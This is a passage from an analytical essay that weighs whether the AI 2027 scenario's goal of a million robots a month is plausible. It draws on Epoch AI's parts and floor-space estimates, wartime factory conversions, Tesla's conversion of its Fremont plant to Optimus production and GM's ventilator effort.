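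*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) found that wartime aircraft plants became more productive when demand for their aircraft rose, and that the gains were concentrated in plants already close to full capacity. Managers who could not easily add workers or machines improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. Ilzetzki digitised archival production records, which let him follow individual production lines over time. Because the military may have given more orders to plants that were already improving, he used changes in demand that came from shifts in military strategy and were unrelated to how well a factory was run.

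Both findings can be true because Field compares manufacturing as a whole with what it had been before the war, while Ilzetzki compares aircraft plants with themselves a few months earlier. Suppose half of an industry's workers stay in jobs where their productivity is 100, and half move from similar jobs to a new product, where their productivity starts at 40 and rises to 80. Productivity doubles in every plant making the new product, but the industry's average falls from 100 to 70 and recovers only to 90.

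Field's result suggests that converted plants would waste a lot at first. OpenBrain could probably afford the expense, but the waste would also use up parts, which may be scarce. Ilzetzki's result is more encouraging, because it suggests that plants improve fastest when they have more orders than they can fill, as the robot factories would. The gains he found were in plants that were already producing, so similar gains would shorten the ramp but not the refit. In Eastern's two assembly plants, the ramp took 17 to 20 of the 27 months.

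## What production statistics and parts counts imply

The world's current supply of reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. One large car plant could probably assemble that many. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain starts by converting a tenth of America's car plants. If those plants made only humanoids, they would need more than twice the current supply of reducers.

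The estimates behind this comparison come from an April 2026 report by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, making demand nearly unlimited and money no obstacle. To estimate how quickly production could grow, they look at past surges in demand, then count the floor space, workers and parts that robot makers would need. A separate document gives the data and methods, along with comparisons to less similar products such as satellites and weight-loss drugs.

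Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. This makes their results a useful baseline, because anything AI 2027 needs beyond them would have to come from superintelligence or from the robots themselves. Their work isn't entirely independent of that scenario, because Kokotajlo gave feedback on it and his AI 2027 co-author Romeo Dean supplied ideas for the section on parts.

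### How many robots the world makes now

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time to double, on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

These are Epoch AI's estimates. Other counts of humanoids for 2025 differ somewhat, partly because some measure installations and others measure shipments or production. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* agrees with Epoch AI's figure. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipments, according to Fortune (2026), while Interact Analysis estimated that manufacturers produced more than 20,000.

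Manufacturers now ship as many humanoids in three months as they did in all of 2025. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives Counterpoint's latest count as more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. A million humanoids a month would be about 190 times the third-quarter rate, down from 750 times the 2025 rate.

Counts of humanoid robots for the first half of 2026 vary widely. Among research firms, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide (GDN Online, 2026), Counterpoint Research (2026) more than 22,000, and IDC nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Chinese industry bodies give much higher numbers. One alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), and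 a committee cited in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) claims more than 40,000. The research firms' range seems safer, because the three roughly agree and the industry bodies have an interest in a large number.

If output were still doubling every six months, it would reach 64,000 in 2026. Counterpoint's figures suggest a slightly lower total and slowing growth. Shipments rose from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter, a pace that doubles them roughly every eight months. Epoch AI had expected a slowdown, because it is much easier to double from a few hundred robots than from a few hundred thousand.

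Few of these robots do useful work. Interact Analysis found that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 were in real-world use, and Counterpoint attributes most of the latest growth to shops, theme parks and public venues. So the surge in demand that Epoch AI imagines hasn't begun.

American companies also start from a very small base. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, by Omdia's count. *Ramping Figure 03 Production* reports that Figure went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. That is a fast increase, but Figure had delivered only a little over 350 of these robots, about two weeks' output at the new rate. Making a million robots a month would take nearly 1,400 factories, each making one an hour, day and night.

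### How fast production grew after past shocks

Epoch AI looked at six cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a complex product. American fighter production, for instance, grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the shock and 2.8 a year after it. Dividing the second factor by the first gives an acceleration of 2.24.

To apply an acceleration to humanoids, Epoch AI uses an example that runs roughly as follows:

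1. By the end of 2027, manufacturers are making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, which is 2.52-fold growth a year.
2. Demand then jumps. If *a* is the acceleration, yearly growth rises to 2.52 × *a*.
3. Growth continues at that rate for three years, so output at the end of 2030 is 200,000 × (2.52 × *a*)³.

The last column of the table works this out for each case.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration | Humanoids a year, end of 2030 |
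|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.24 | 36 million |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.74 | 17 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.45 | 10 million |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1x | 4.65x | 4.65 | 320 million |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.19 | 5 million |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | About 1x | 1.7x | 1.7 | 16 million |

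Epoch AI concludes that demand shocks speed up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times "in the most comparable cases", and estimates 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. Four of the six accelerations fall within that 1.4 to 2.2 range if the fighters' 2.24 is rounded to 2.2. However, the fighters' row gives 36 million humanoids, which is above Epoch AI's upper estimate. The acceleration for rubber is far above the range, and that for drones is below it.

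Epoch AI's report doesn't explain why those two cases are less comparable, and they are arguably more so. The drones are the only robots in the table, and synthetic rubber is the case that started from almost nothing, as humanoids nearly do. However, the drone row probably covers drones of every kind, although Epoch AI labels it as FPV drones, the small ones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Epoch AI notes that production of FPV drones rose from artisan workshops to over two million a year, and the row's growth of 1.32-fold a year seems much too slow for that.

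Leaving out two of the six cases matters because the calculation cubes the acceleration. With all six, the forecast ranges from 5 million to 320 million humanoids a year, and the top figure is hard to believe.

Using accelerations at all is also a problem, because an industry that was hardly growing can speed up a lot without growing very fast. Humanoid output, by contrast, was already growing 2.5-fold a year in the example. Multiplying that by the fighters' acceleration gives 5.6-fold growth a year for three years, which is faster than any industry in the table grew. If humanoid output instead grew at the rates that followed the shocks, it would reach between 0.5 and 20 million a year by the end of 2030, and it would pass 12 million only at the rates for American tanks and rubber.

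The growth rates are probably more informative than the accelerations. Even in wartime, none of these industries grew more than about 4.7-fold a year. Kokotajlo's guess that robot production could grow tenfold a year without superintelligence is more than double that. Going from 200,000 humanoids a year to AI 2027's 12 million would be a 60-fold increase. That would take two years and nine months at the rate American tank production grew, and four years at the rate American fighter production grew.

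### Floor space and workers

Epoch AI estimates robot output per square foot from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the American company Agility makes humanoids. The factory's target is 10,000 robots a year. Epoch AI assumes that Agility will achieve about 60% of that, or roughly 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot a year.

Output per square foot gives some support to AI 2027's assumption of one robot per car. At 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, making 12 million a year would take about 133 million square feet. American car plants make a million cars a month, which at 0.1 cars per square foot per year implies about 120 million square feet.

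But RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, between a fortieth and a twelfth of the 6,000 that Epoch AI assumes. Low demand may explain much of the shortfall, since Agility has no reason to make robots it can't sell. Still, the figure of one robot per car depends on a production target that Agility hasn't come near.

In Epoch AI's example, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants of around 5.5 million square feet each. At the same rate, 12 million would take about 24. Sixteen plants the size of Tesla's Shanghai factory could make 12 million if they built one robot in place of each car, because Shanghai produces more cars per square foot than Epoch AI's average.

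Epoch AI's labour figures imply about 48,000 people to build the 24 plants and between 48,000 and 144,000 to run them. The plan for RoboFab is 500 workers in 70,000 square feet. At that ratio, 133 million square feet of factory would need about 950,000 workers, more than six times the top of the range. Epoch AI notes that RoboFab's staffing ratio is higher than car plants need, and expects larger factories to use labour more efficiently. They probably would, but the gap is large, and the car plants that General Motors converted in 1942 needed far more workers than in peacetime.

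In AI 2027, many people have lost their jobs to AI, so training workers could be harder than finding them. Epoch AI expects companies to train workers during the year or so it takes to build a factory, but a conversion that took only a few months would leave less time.

### Why converting assembly plants doesn't produce more reducers

For each part of a humanoid, Epoch AI divided the number the world makes in a year by the number one robot needs. The result is the most humanoids that current supply could support. The third column shows how many times larger supply would have to be for 12 million humanoids.

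| Part | Humanoids a year on present supply | Increase needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24x |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24x |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 12x |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 10x |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 10x |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 8x |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2,500,000 | 5x |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 3x |
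| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 3x |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring aren't in the table because manufacturers already make far more than robots would need. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the world's cameras. For motors and some other parts, Epoch AI thinks its ceilings are probably too low, since public production data is scarce.

Reducers are the scarcest parts. Planetary reducers suit joints that bear heavy loads, such as those in the thighs. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and strain wave reducers fit into small spaces such as wrists. Epoch AI's robot has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of either type alone would limit output to about 500,000 robots a year.

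The true limit is lower, because the calculation assigns the entire world supply of reducers to humanoids. Other machines need reducers too, including the robotic arms that factories would use to make humanoids, and quadrupeds, which need about four planetary reducers each.

Converting a car assembly plant adds space, power and workers for assembling robots, but not reducers, which come from specialised suppliers with their own precision machines. If OpenBrain converted ten assembly plants instead of one, each would get a tenth as many reducers, and total output would stay the same. Converting a parts plant, such as one that makes automatic gearboxes, might help more. Automatic gearboxes contain planetary gears, so these plants already have some of the machines and skills, though a robot's reducers would need different designs and probably finer tolerances.

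Epoch AI expects the supply of reducers to grow. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of computer chips, and can be made without a clean room. Chinese companies are investing heavily and accepting low profits, and they work close to their customers, which lets them improve designs quickly. Epoch AI treats a doubling of supply by 2028 and a fourfold increase by 2030 as reasonable minimums. It thinks a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

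AI 2027's 12 million would need a 24-fold increase, which is near the top of that range, but the timing differs. To reach 24 times present supply in three years, suppliers would have to double their output about every eight months. To reach it in one year, they would have to double output every two and a half months. Even if supply had already doubled by the time superintelligence arrived, it would still have to grow twelvefold. New reducer factories would also need machine tools for cutting and grinding gears, and Binder expects machine tools to be scarce.

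The robot's design could ease or worsen the shortage. Epoch AI's parts list implies 22 reducers per robot for a fairly cheap humanoid without very dexterous hands. Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) gives 28 to 44 actuators (the powered units that move the joints) per robot. Some actuators use screws instead of reducers, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but Epoch AI's robot looks like a simple one. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. Epoch AI thinks the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if the industry moved toward hands like these.

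But a robot that moves boxes doesn't need fingers like that, and better software has let robots with simple grippers do quite precise work. Superintelligences should be good at writing such software, so they might increase first-year output more by making crude robots useful than by speeding up the factories.

### Twelve million robots, with and without drones

AI 2027's million robots a month include more than humanoids, so we can compare two cases. In the first, all 12 million robots a year are humanoids. In the second, they are an arbitrary mix of six million drones, four million wheeled robots and two million humanoids.

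| What the humanoids need | 12 million humanoids | Mix with 2 million humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Floor space | 133 million sq ft | 22 million sq ft |
| Large plants | 24 | 4 |
| Planetary reducers | 72 million | 12 million |
| Cycloidal reducers | 48 million | 8 million |
| Strain wave reducers | 144 million | 24 million |
| Increase in scarcest reducers | 24x | 4x |
| Increase in humanoids since 2025 | 750x | 125x |

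The drones and wheeled robots in the mix would hardly strain existing production. Six million drones is less than 40% of the number manufacturers made in 2025, and four million wheeled robots is about an eighth of that year's output of wheeled robots. By a simple count, the world passed AI 2027's figure some time ago. In 2025, manufacturers made about 50 million robots of the five types that Epoch AI covers, or over four million a month.

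The robots in AI 2027 have to build factories and make more robots, and a robot vacuum cleaner or small drone can do very little of that. A wheeled robot can work in a factory if it has an arm, but a precise arm needs reducers in its joints, so it is subject to the same shortage. The number of reducers may therefore be a better guide than the number of robots to how much industrial work a batch of robots can do.

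The mix makes AI 2027's headline figure much easier to defend, but also less impressive, because 10 million of the 12 million robots would be machines that companies already know how to mass-produce. The scenario's later doublings would have to start from the other two million.

### How much faster than humans

Epoch AI combined its estimates of factories and parts into a forecast for the end of 2030, three years after a demand shock at the end of 2027. Superintelligence also arrives at the end of 2027 in AI 2027's race ending, so the two forecasts are easy to compare. In Epoch AI's example, companies spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years of rapid growth.

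Epoch AI considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by then. It finds 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer suppliers expand aggressively, and more than 15 million possible only with unusually good luck. It prefers these numbers to the 10 to 30 million based on past shocks. This seems right, since the parts estimates account for limits that wartime growth rates don't reflect.

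This range doesn't give the time needed to reach 12 million a year, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that output starts at 200,000 a year, grows at a steady rate to the level Epoch AI gives for the end of 2030, and continues growing at that rate. The race ending allows 12 months from superintelligence to a million robots a month. The slowdown ending allows four or five months from the first conversions, and the table uses five.

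| Epoch AI's view of output by the end of 2030 | Time to reach 12 million a year | Speed-up factor, race ending | Speed-up factor, slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly achievable (1.5 to 3 million) | 54 to 73 months | 4.5 to 6 | 11 to 15 |
| Plausible (5 to 10 million) | 38 to 46 months | 3 to 4 | 8 to 9 |
| Needs unusual luck (15 million) | 34 months | 3 | 7 |

The times in the upper rows are probably somewhat too long. Companies would spend the first year building, so they would be growing faster than average by the end of 2030.

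On Epoch AI's middle estimate, the race ending requires a speed-up factor of three or four even with 12 million humanoids. This is close to the factor of three that Alexander took from Willow Run and below the factor of five in AI 2027. The slowdown ending requires a factor of eight or nine, well above both. With only two million humanoids, the middle estimate is 21 to 26 months at human speed, so the race ending would require a factor of about two and the slowdown ending four or five.

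AI 2027's factor of five applies to converting factories, whereas the factors calculated from Epoch AI's forecast apply to everything that limits output. Epoch AI estimates that companies can already retool an American car plant in 6 to 10 months, so doing that five times faster would save less than a year. If reducer makers still took three years to expand, the converted plants would spend most of that time short of parts. To reach 12 million humanoids a year on AI 2027's schedule, superintelligences would have to speed up the suppliers and the suppliers' machine-tool makers by about as much as they sped up the car plants.

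### What forecasters expect by 2030

Market researchers, who aren't assuming a sudden leap in what robots can do, expect much lower output. IDC (2026) forecasts a little over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts about half a million. In March, Bank of America forecast 1.2 million (Fortune, 2026), but its forecast of 90,000 for 2026 now looks too high. AI 2027 requires at least ten times the output in any of these forecasts, two years earlier.

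Epoch AI also released a series of ten forecasting questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. According to Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*, where Rivière posts questions under a pseudonym, forecasters in early December 2026 gave an 80% chance that some organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. This is consistent with Alexander's view that money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

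They were more cautious about what robots will be able to do, and estimated that general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own in August 2032. In June 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030. If those dates are right, the demand shock in Epoch AI's example comes several years too early. However, only 16 and 19 people had answered these questions, and someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 would presumably expect the robots sooner too.

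A separate Metaculus question, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), covers robots for housework. The estimate was about 3.5 million sold in total before 2031, which AI 2027's factories would make in three and a half months if they made only humanoids.

The forecast that matters most for converting American car plants may be that Chinese manufacturers will ship about 67% of the world's high-precision reducers by the end of 2030, although only 11 people had contributed to that estimate. In AI 2027's race ending, the United States builds its robot industry during an arms race with China. If China cut off the supply, American companies would have to build most of a reducer industry themselves before they could run the converted plants at full capacity.

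## Car plants being retooled today

Tesla is converting part of its car plant in Fremont, California, to make humanoid robots. It made its last Model S and Model X cars there in May 2026, and by 21 October, less than six months later, it was making its Optimus robot in the same space. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects the new line to take at least another year to reach its planned rate of a million robots a year.

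Fremont is the closest modern counterpart to the conversions in AI 2027's slowdown ending. It is also a fair test of how quickly humans can convert a plant, because Kokotajlo used Musk as his main example of how fast a well-run company can move.

### From the last car to the first robot

Musk announced the conversion on an earnings call on 28 January 2026. He expected to "wind down S and X production next quarter" (Gizmodo, 2026), and Tesla did so. Tesla said the freed space would let it build a million Optimus robots a year (Mathews, 2026, *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI*).

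Tesla closed custom orders at the end of March, ended regular production in early April and then built 350 final cars, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026). The last two left the line on 9 May, just over 14 weeks after the announcement (date from Dallas Express' *Tesla Shuts Down Model S/X Line*, 2026).

By the time the last car was finished, workers had already taken much of the line apart. Musk explained on the April earnings call (Alvarez 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*) that final assembly is only the end of a long chain that also makes battery packs, motors and other parts. Workers dismantled the equipment for small parts first, then for larger sub-assemblies, and left final assembly until last. Counting from the last car therefore makes the conversion look somewhat quicker than it was.

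Musk said dismantling a huge line takes at least a few months, and installing, wiring and testing a new one takes several more. He said doing all of it in four months would be "insanely fast", and he didn't think any other company had ever done it. He may have been exaggerating. In 1943, workers at General Motors' Tarrytown plant had a new conveyor running 15 weeks after they began dismantling the old equipment, though they were only adding space for parts they already made.

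Four months after the last car would have been early September, but Musk guessed that production would start in late July or August. In July, Tesla reported in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that it had decommissioned the car lines and was installing the first robot lines. It still listed the plant's status as "Construction".

*特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla announced on 21 October that production had begun, and described the robots as its first of production quality. Tesla didn't give a start date, so the switch took at most five and a half months. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported in late September that Tesla was already building several hundred robots a week. If those came from the new line, the switch took no more than four and a half months.

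| Step | Date Tesla gave in advance | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Last Model S and Model X | Second quarter of 2026 | 9 May 2026 |
| First robots from the Fremont line | Late July or August 2026 | By 21 October 2026 |
| First deliveries outside Tesla | Around the end of 2027 | Not yet |
| A million robots a year at Fremont | October 2027 or later | Not yet |
| First robots from a new plant in Texas | Around summer 2027 | Most of the steel frame up by September 2026 |

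Tesla met the first date and came within about two months of the second. Its output forecasts have been much less accurate. In January 2025 it aimed to make several thousand Optimus robots that year (Fortune, 2025), but by Omdia's count it shipped a few hundred at most. Its date for making a million robots a year therefore deserves less trust than its dates for the building work did.

### Why Tesla expects a slow ramp

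In October, Musk said Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the Fremont line but would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach full rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Full rate is about 20,000 robots a week. In early December, he put large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*). This is the same window he gave in October, and he didn't say how many robots "at scale" means (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

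Tesla hasn't published its Optimus output. Its October update changed Fremont's status to "Early Ramp" but gave no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). The best available figure is therefore Lambert's several hundred robots a week.

If that means between 300 and 900, Tesla has to multiply its output by between 22 and 67 to reach 20,000. The Linden plant multiplied its output of Wildcats by 15 during 1943, and Ford multiplied Willow Run's output by about 12 between January 1943 and April 1944. Robots are much simpler than warplanes, but Tesla is still planning a steeper increase than either plant managed in wartime.

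Musk's main explanation for the slow start is that every part of the robot is new. When Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors, windscreens and body panels from companies that already made them. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," he said on the July call, according to the transcript from AllMind (2026). Tesla has had to find suppliers and help them set up, or make the parts itself. Musk called Optimus the hardest product to scale that Tesla has ever made, and said the early part of the production ramp would be "quite flat and long".

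He has good reason to talk Optimus up, since he expects it to be the biggest product ever, so his warnings are more believable than his targets. By "no supply chain" he presumably meant that nobody was making parts to Tesla's designs in anything like the quantities it needs. The phrase can't be literally true, because suppliers already make millions of reducers a year, and Tesla was auditing Chinese suppliers for mass production in September, according to *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026).

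Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and Musk said that production will move only as fast as "the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part in the entire 10,000". If each part had a 99.9% chance of being ready on time, about ten would be late, and any one of them could hold up the line. Better management would reduce the number of late parts, but for an even chance of having none, each part would need a 99.993% chance of being on time, assuming that delays to different parts were unrelated.

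The hands are the hardest of these parts. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant wear, and unlike human skin they can't heal. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk and a Tesla engineer discussed this on the October call. The engineer also mentioned custom gears that aren't yet reliable enough. Musk wants to be sure a robot won't wear out after a month of use. Parts of the design are therefore still changing after Tesla has installed most of the line, much as the B-24 kept changing while Ford was trying to mass-produce it.

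Chips could limit later growth in robot production. Musk said in July that Tesla "simply won't have enough AI chips" to scale up Optimus unless it goes ahead with Terafab, a huge chip factory it is planning with SpaceX. Epoch AI's table of scarce parts doesn't include the AI chips that control a robot. Converting more car plants would not increase the supply of these chips or of reducers.

Money seems to be a smaller problem. Musk told his staff to spend as fast as they could without being too wasteful, and in July Tesla expected to invest more than $25 billion in 2026 across all its projects. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla had cut that forecast to about $20 billion by October. A company held back mainly by money would probably not leave $5 billion of its planned spending unspent.

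Fremont is probably too pessimistic a guide to AI 2027 in one respect. Tesla's robots can't yet do much useful work, so it plans to put 10,000 to 20,000 of them in an "Optimus Academy", where they will practise tasks and generate training data. Building that many at 500 a week would take roughly five to nine months. A superintelligence could presumably write much better software from the start, so a converted plant could send its first robots straight to work, though they would still need hands that last.

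### Ten robots for each car

The plan for Fremont suggests that AI 2027 may underestimate how many robots a car plant can make. Tesla used to list the capacity of its Model S and Model X lines as 100,000 cars a year. According to Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), the line replacing them is meant to make a million robots a year. That is ten robots for each car, close to the nine implied by Todd's calculation from weight, whereas AI 2027 assumes one. At ten robots per car, the plants that OpenBrain converts first could make all of the scenario's million robots a month.

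But so far this capacity is only planned. Tesla is making 500 robots a week, or about 26,000 a year, which is one robot for every four cars the old lines could have made. The Model S and Model X were also large luxury cars that Tesla made in small numbers. A plant that makes cheaper cars quickly would probably get fewer robots for each car it gave up, because it already makes more cars in the same space.

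Tesla doesn't seem to be reusing much of the old machinery. Musk described dismantling the entire line and installing "a whole new line". So Tesla is mostly reusing the building, which saves time at the start but doesn't make it easier to obtain 10,000 new parts.

### Ford's Louisville plant and the alternative of building new

Epoch AI's estimate that an American company can retool a whole assembly plant in 6 to 10 months fits Fremont quite well. Its own example, Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, is weaker. Epoch AI states that Ford converted the plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, but the refit was only about four months old when Epoch AI published that claim in April 2026, because Ford had made the Escape, a petrol SUV, there until December 2025.

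Ford announced the project in August 2025 and promised customers the plant's new electric pickup in 2027, so the gap between the last Escape and the first delivery will be at least a year. That is consistent with 8 to 10 months of building work if Ford spends the rest of the time testing the line and building early trucks. The Louisville conversion is easier than converting a car plant to make robots, since Ford is replacing one vehicle with another.

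How much time a conversion saves depends on how long a new plant would take to build. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries. In China, one usually takes 10 to 12 months and can take as little as 6 to 9. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months, about as long as an American retool. Epoch AI concludes that conversion is less useful in China. If so, the arms race in AI 2027 would be lopsided, because American companies would rely on conversion for speed while Chinese companies could build new plants quickly.

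Tesla is also building a new robot factory beside its car plant in Texas. Construction began at the end of March 2026, and Musk said in April that production would probably start around the summer of 2027. If Tesla meets that schedule, the factory will take about 15 months, well under Epoch AI's figure of two years for the West. At Fremont, Tesla made its first robots less than nine months after Musk announced the conversion, so the existing building may have saved about half a year.

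Tesla wants its new Texas plant to make 10 million robots a year in the long term, a figure Musk called aspirational. The converted plant would make only 1 million, bringing the total to 11 million a year, close to AI 2027's 12 million. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, has also chosen a new American factory for its robots, with a planned capacity of 30,000 a year. Tesla is therefore using conversion to start early, while Hyundai's plan doesn't include it.

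### Ventilators at a car parts plant

General Motors converted a plant much faster than this during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 20 March 2020, when hospitals feared a shortage, it announced that it would help Ventec Life Systems, a small company in Washington State, make more of its ventilators. GM used a plant in Kokomo, Indiana, that made electronic parts for cars. The first ventilators shipped to hospitals on 17 April, 28 days after the announcement. By the end of August the two companies had delivered all 30,000 that the federal government had ordered.

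In this case both the refit and the ramp were fast. From mid-April to the end of August, Kokomo averaged well over 6,000 ventilators a month, and GM finished the order on schedule. This is evidence against the view that a ramp must take a year or more.

The main reason is that GM was copying a finished product. Ventec had already designed and tested its ventilator, obtained regulatory approval and begun selling it. It could give GM drawings, a parts list and test procedures, and its staff could teach GM's workers to assemble the ventilator. GM's buyers had to find many more parts, but they knew exactly which ones they needed. GM had relied on Grumman in the same way in 1942, and had its first fighter flying within seven months.

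A ventilator is also small enough to assemble on a bench, so Kokomo needed no large presses or overhead cranes. And the order was small by the standards of AI 2027. At Kokomo's average rate, a million ventilators would have taken about twelve years.

Superintelligences could mass-produce an existing humanoid instead of designing a better one, as GM did with Ventec's ventilator. Kokotajlo describes something close to this in a LessWrong comment, where the AIs start from the blueprints of current robots and improve them only slightly. The difficulty is finding a humanoid as finished as the ventilator was. Optimus wouldn't qualify today, because its hands still wear out. It might by 2028, and AI 2027's schedule would then be considerably easier to believe.

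### Where the time goes at Fremont

The table divides Tesla's conversion into stages and applies AI 2027's speed-up factor of five to each. The figure for the refit assumes that production starts on the latest possible date, and the figure for the ramp is based on Musk's minimum of one year.

| Stage | Dates | Months | Five times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winding down the cars | 28 January to 9 May 2026 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
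| Refitting the space | 9 May to 21 October 2026 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Ramp to a million a year | 21 October 2026 to October 2027 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Total | | About 21 | About 4 |

Four months is almost exactly the time between the first conversions and a million robots a month in AI 2027's slowdown ending. Tesla's experience therefore doesn't refute the scenario, but it shows how much the forecast depends on how quickly production ramps up. If superintelligences made the first two stages five times faster but the ramp-up still took a year, the whole conversion would take about 14 months.

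Even four months might not be enough, because a single plant like Fremont would make only about 83,000 robots a month. The AI 2027 scenario would require twelve such plants, all increasing production at the same time and needing the same scarce parts. Tesla has one such line, and its suppliers already can't keep up, according to Lambert's September report.

The first two rows record what Tesla has done, but the third is a forecast by Musk, who often misses his deadlines. If the ramp took six months longer than his minimum, the total would be about 27 months, the same as at GM's Eastern Aircraft Division in the 1940s. No converted car plant has yet produced humanoids in volume. The first actual figure for how long that takes will come from Fremont in late 2027 at the earliest, which is when superintelligence arrives in AI 2027's race ending.

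## Whether superintelligent direction would make conversion several times faster

AI 2027 assumes that superintelligence would convert factories about five times as fast as people did in the Second World War, while Alexander assumes three times and Todd guesses two to ten. No experiment has tested these figures, because no superintelligence exists. Better management by a superintelligence could save most of the time if conversions are slow mainly because of mistakes, poor coordination and training, but it would save much less if most of the time is spent waiting for machines to arrive and tests to finish.

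### Managing every part at once

Alexander thinks a shortage of good managers is a large part of the problem, and his example is Elon Musk. On Patel's podcast, Alexander suggested that SpaceX had moved two to five times faster than NASA, partly because Musk goes from worker to worker asking how each part is coming along and whether it could go faster. But a rocket's supply chain has 10,000 parts, and Musk doesn't have time to check on them all. A superintelligence could assign a separate copy of itself to each part full time. Patel joked that such an AI needn't be smart, since it just yells at every worker, and Alexander agreed that this was more or less his model.

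A company can't ship a product until the last part is ready, and managers with time for only a few parts have to guess which ones will be late. They fix one and then find out about the next. AIs watching every part could work on all the late ones at the same time, which would help a company like Tesla, whose Optimus robot has about 10,000 unique parts. But it would help only with parts that are late because nobody was paying attention to them. The Optimus hand, for example, still wears out even though Musk has paid it plenty of attention.

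Patel thought Alexander's example of SpaceX was a poor one. The company needed two decades of experiments to get from a small rocket to a very large one, and many of them failed in ways nobody expected. Even with Musk in charge, its engineers had to build things and test them.

Kokotajlo answered that superintelligences would need fewer experiments. He imagines about a million of them, thinking 50 to 100 times faster than people, but he considers their ability to learn more from each experiment the biggest advantage. Suppose that human engineers need ten rounds of testing to get a robot hand right, and each round takes a month. AIs that needed only three rounds would finish in three months instead of ten. Thinking faster would save little time in this example, because the engineers spend most of the ten months waiting for results. So testing time can shrink, but nobody knows by how much.

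### Workers with phones

Kokotajlo made a fuller case in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025 for 80,000 Hours. He said that a worker coached by phone, as in the race ending, would not need to know anything about construction, and he called such a person a "moist robot".

Wartime experience suggests that AI coaching would save significant time. GM's Trenton plant put nearly 2,600 people through courses in ten months, and few of the recruits at Willow Run had ever worked on an aircraft. An AI watching the assembly of the first Avenger might have noticed a worker installing a fuel valve backwards. Coaching can't replace practice, since a person who knows where a rivet goes may still drive it badly. But it would probably shorten training a lot, and it requires no new hardware.

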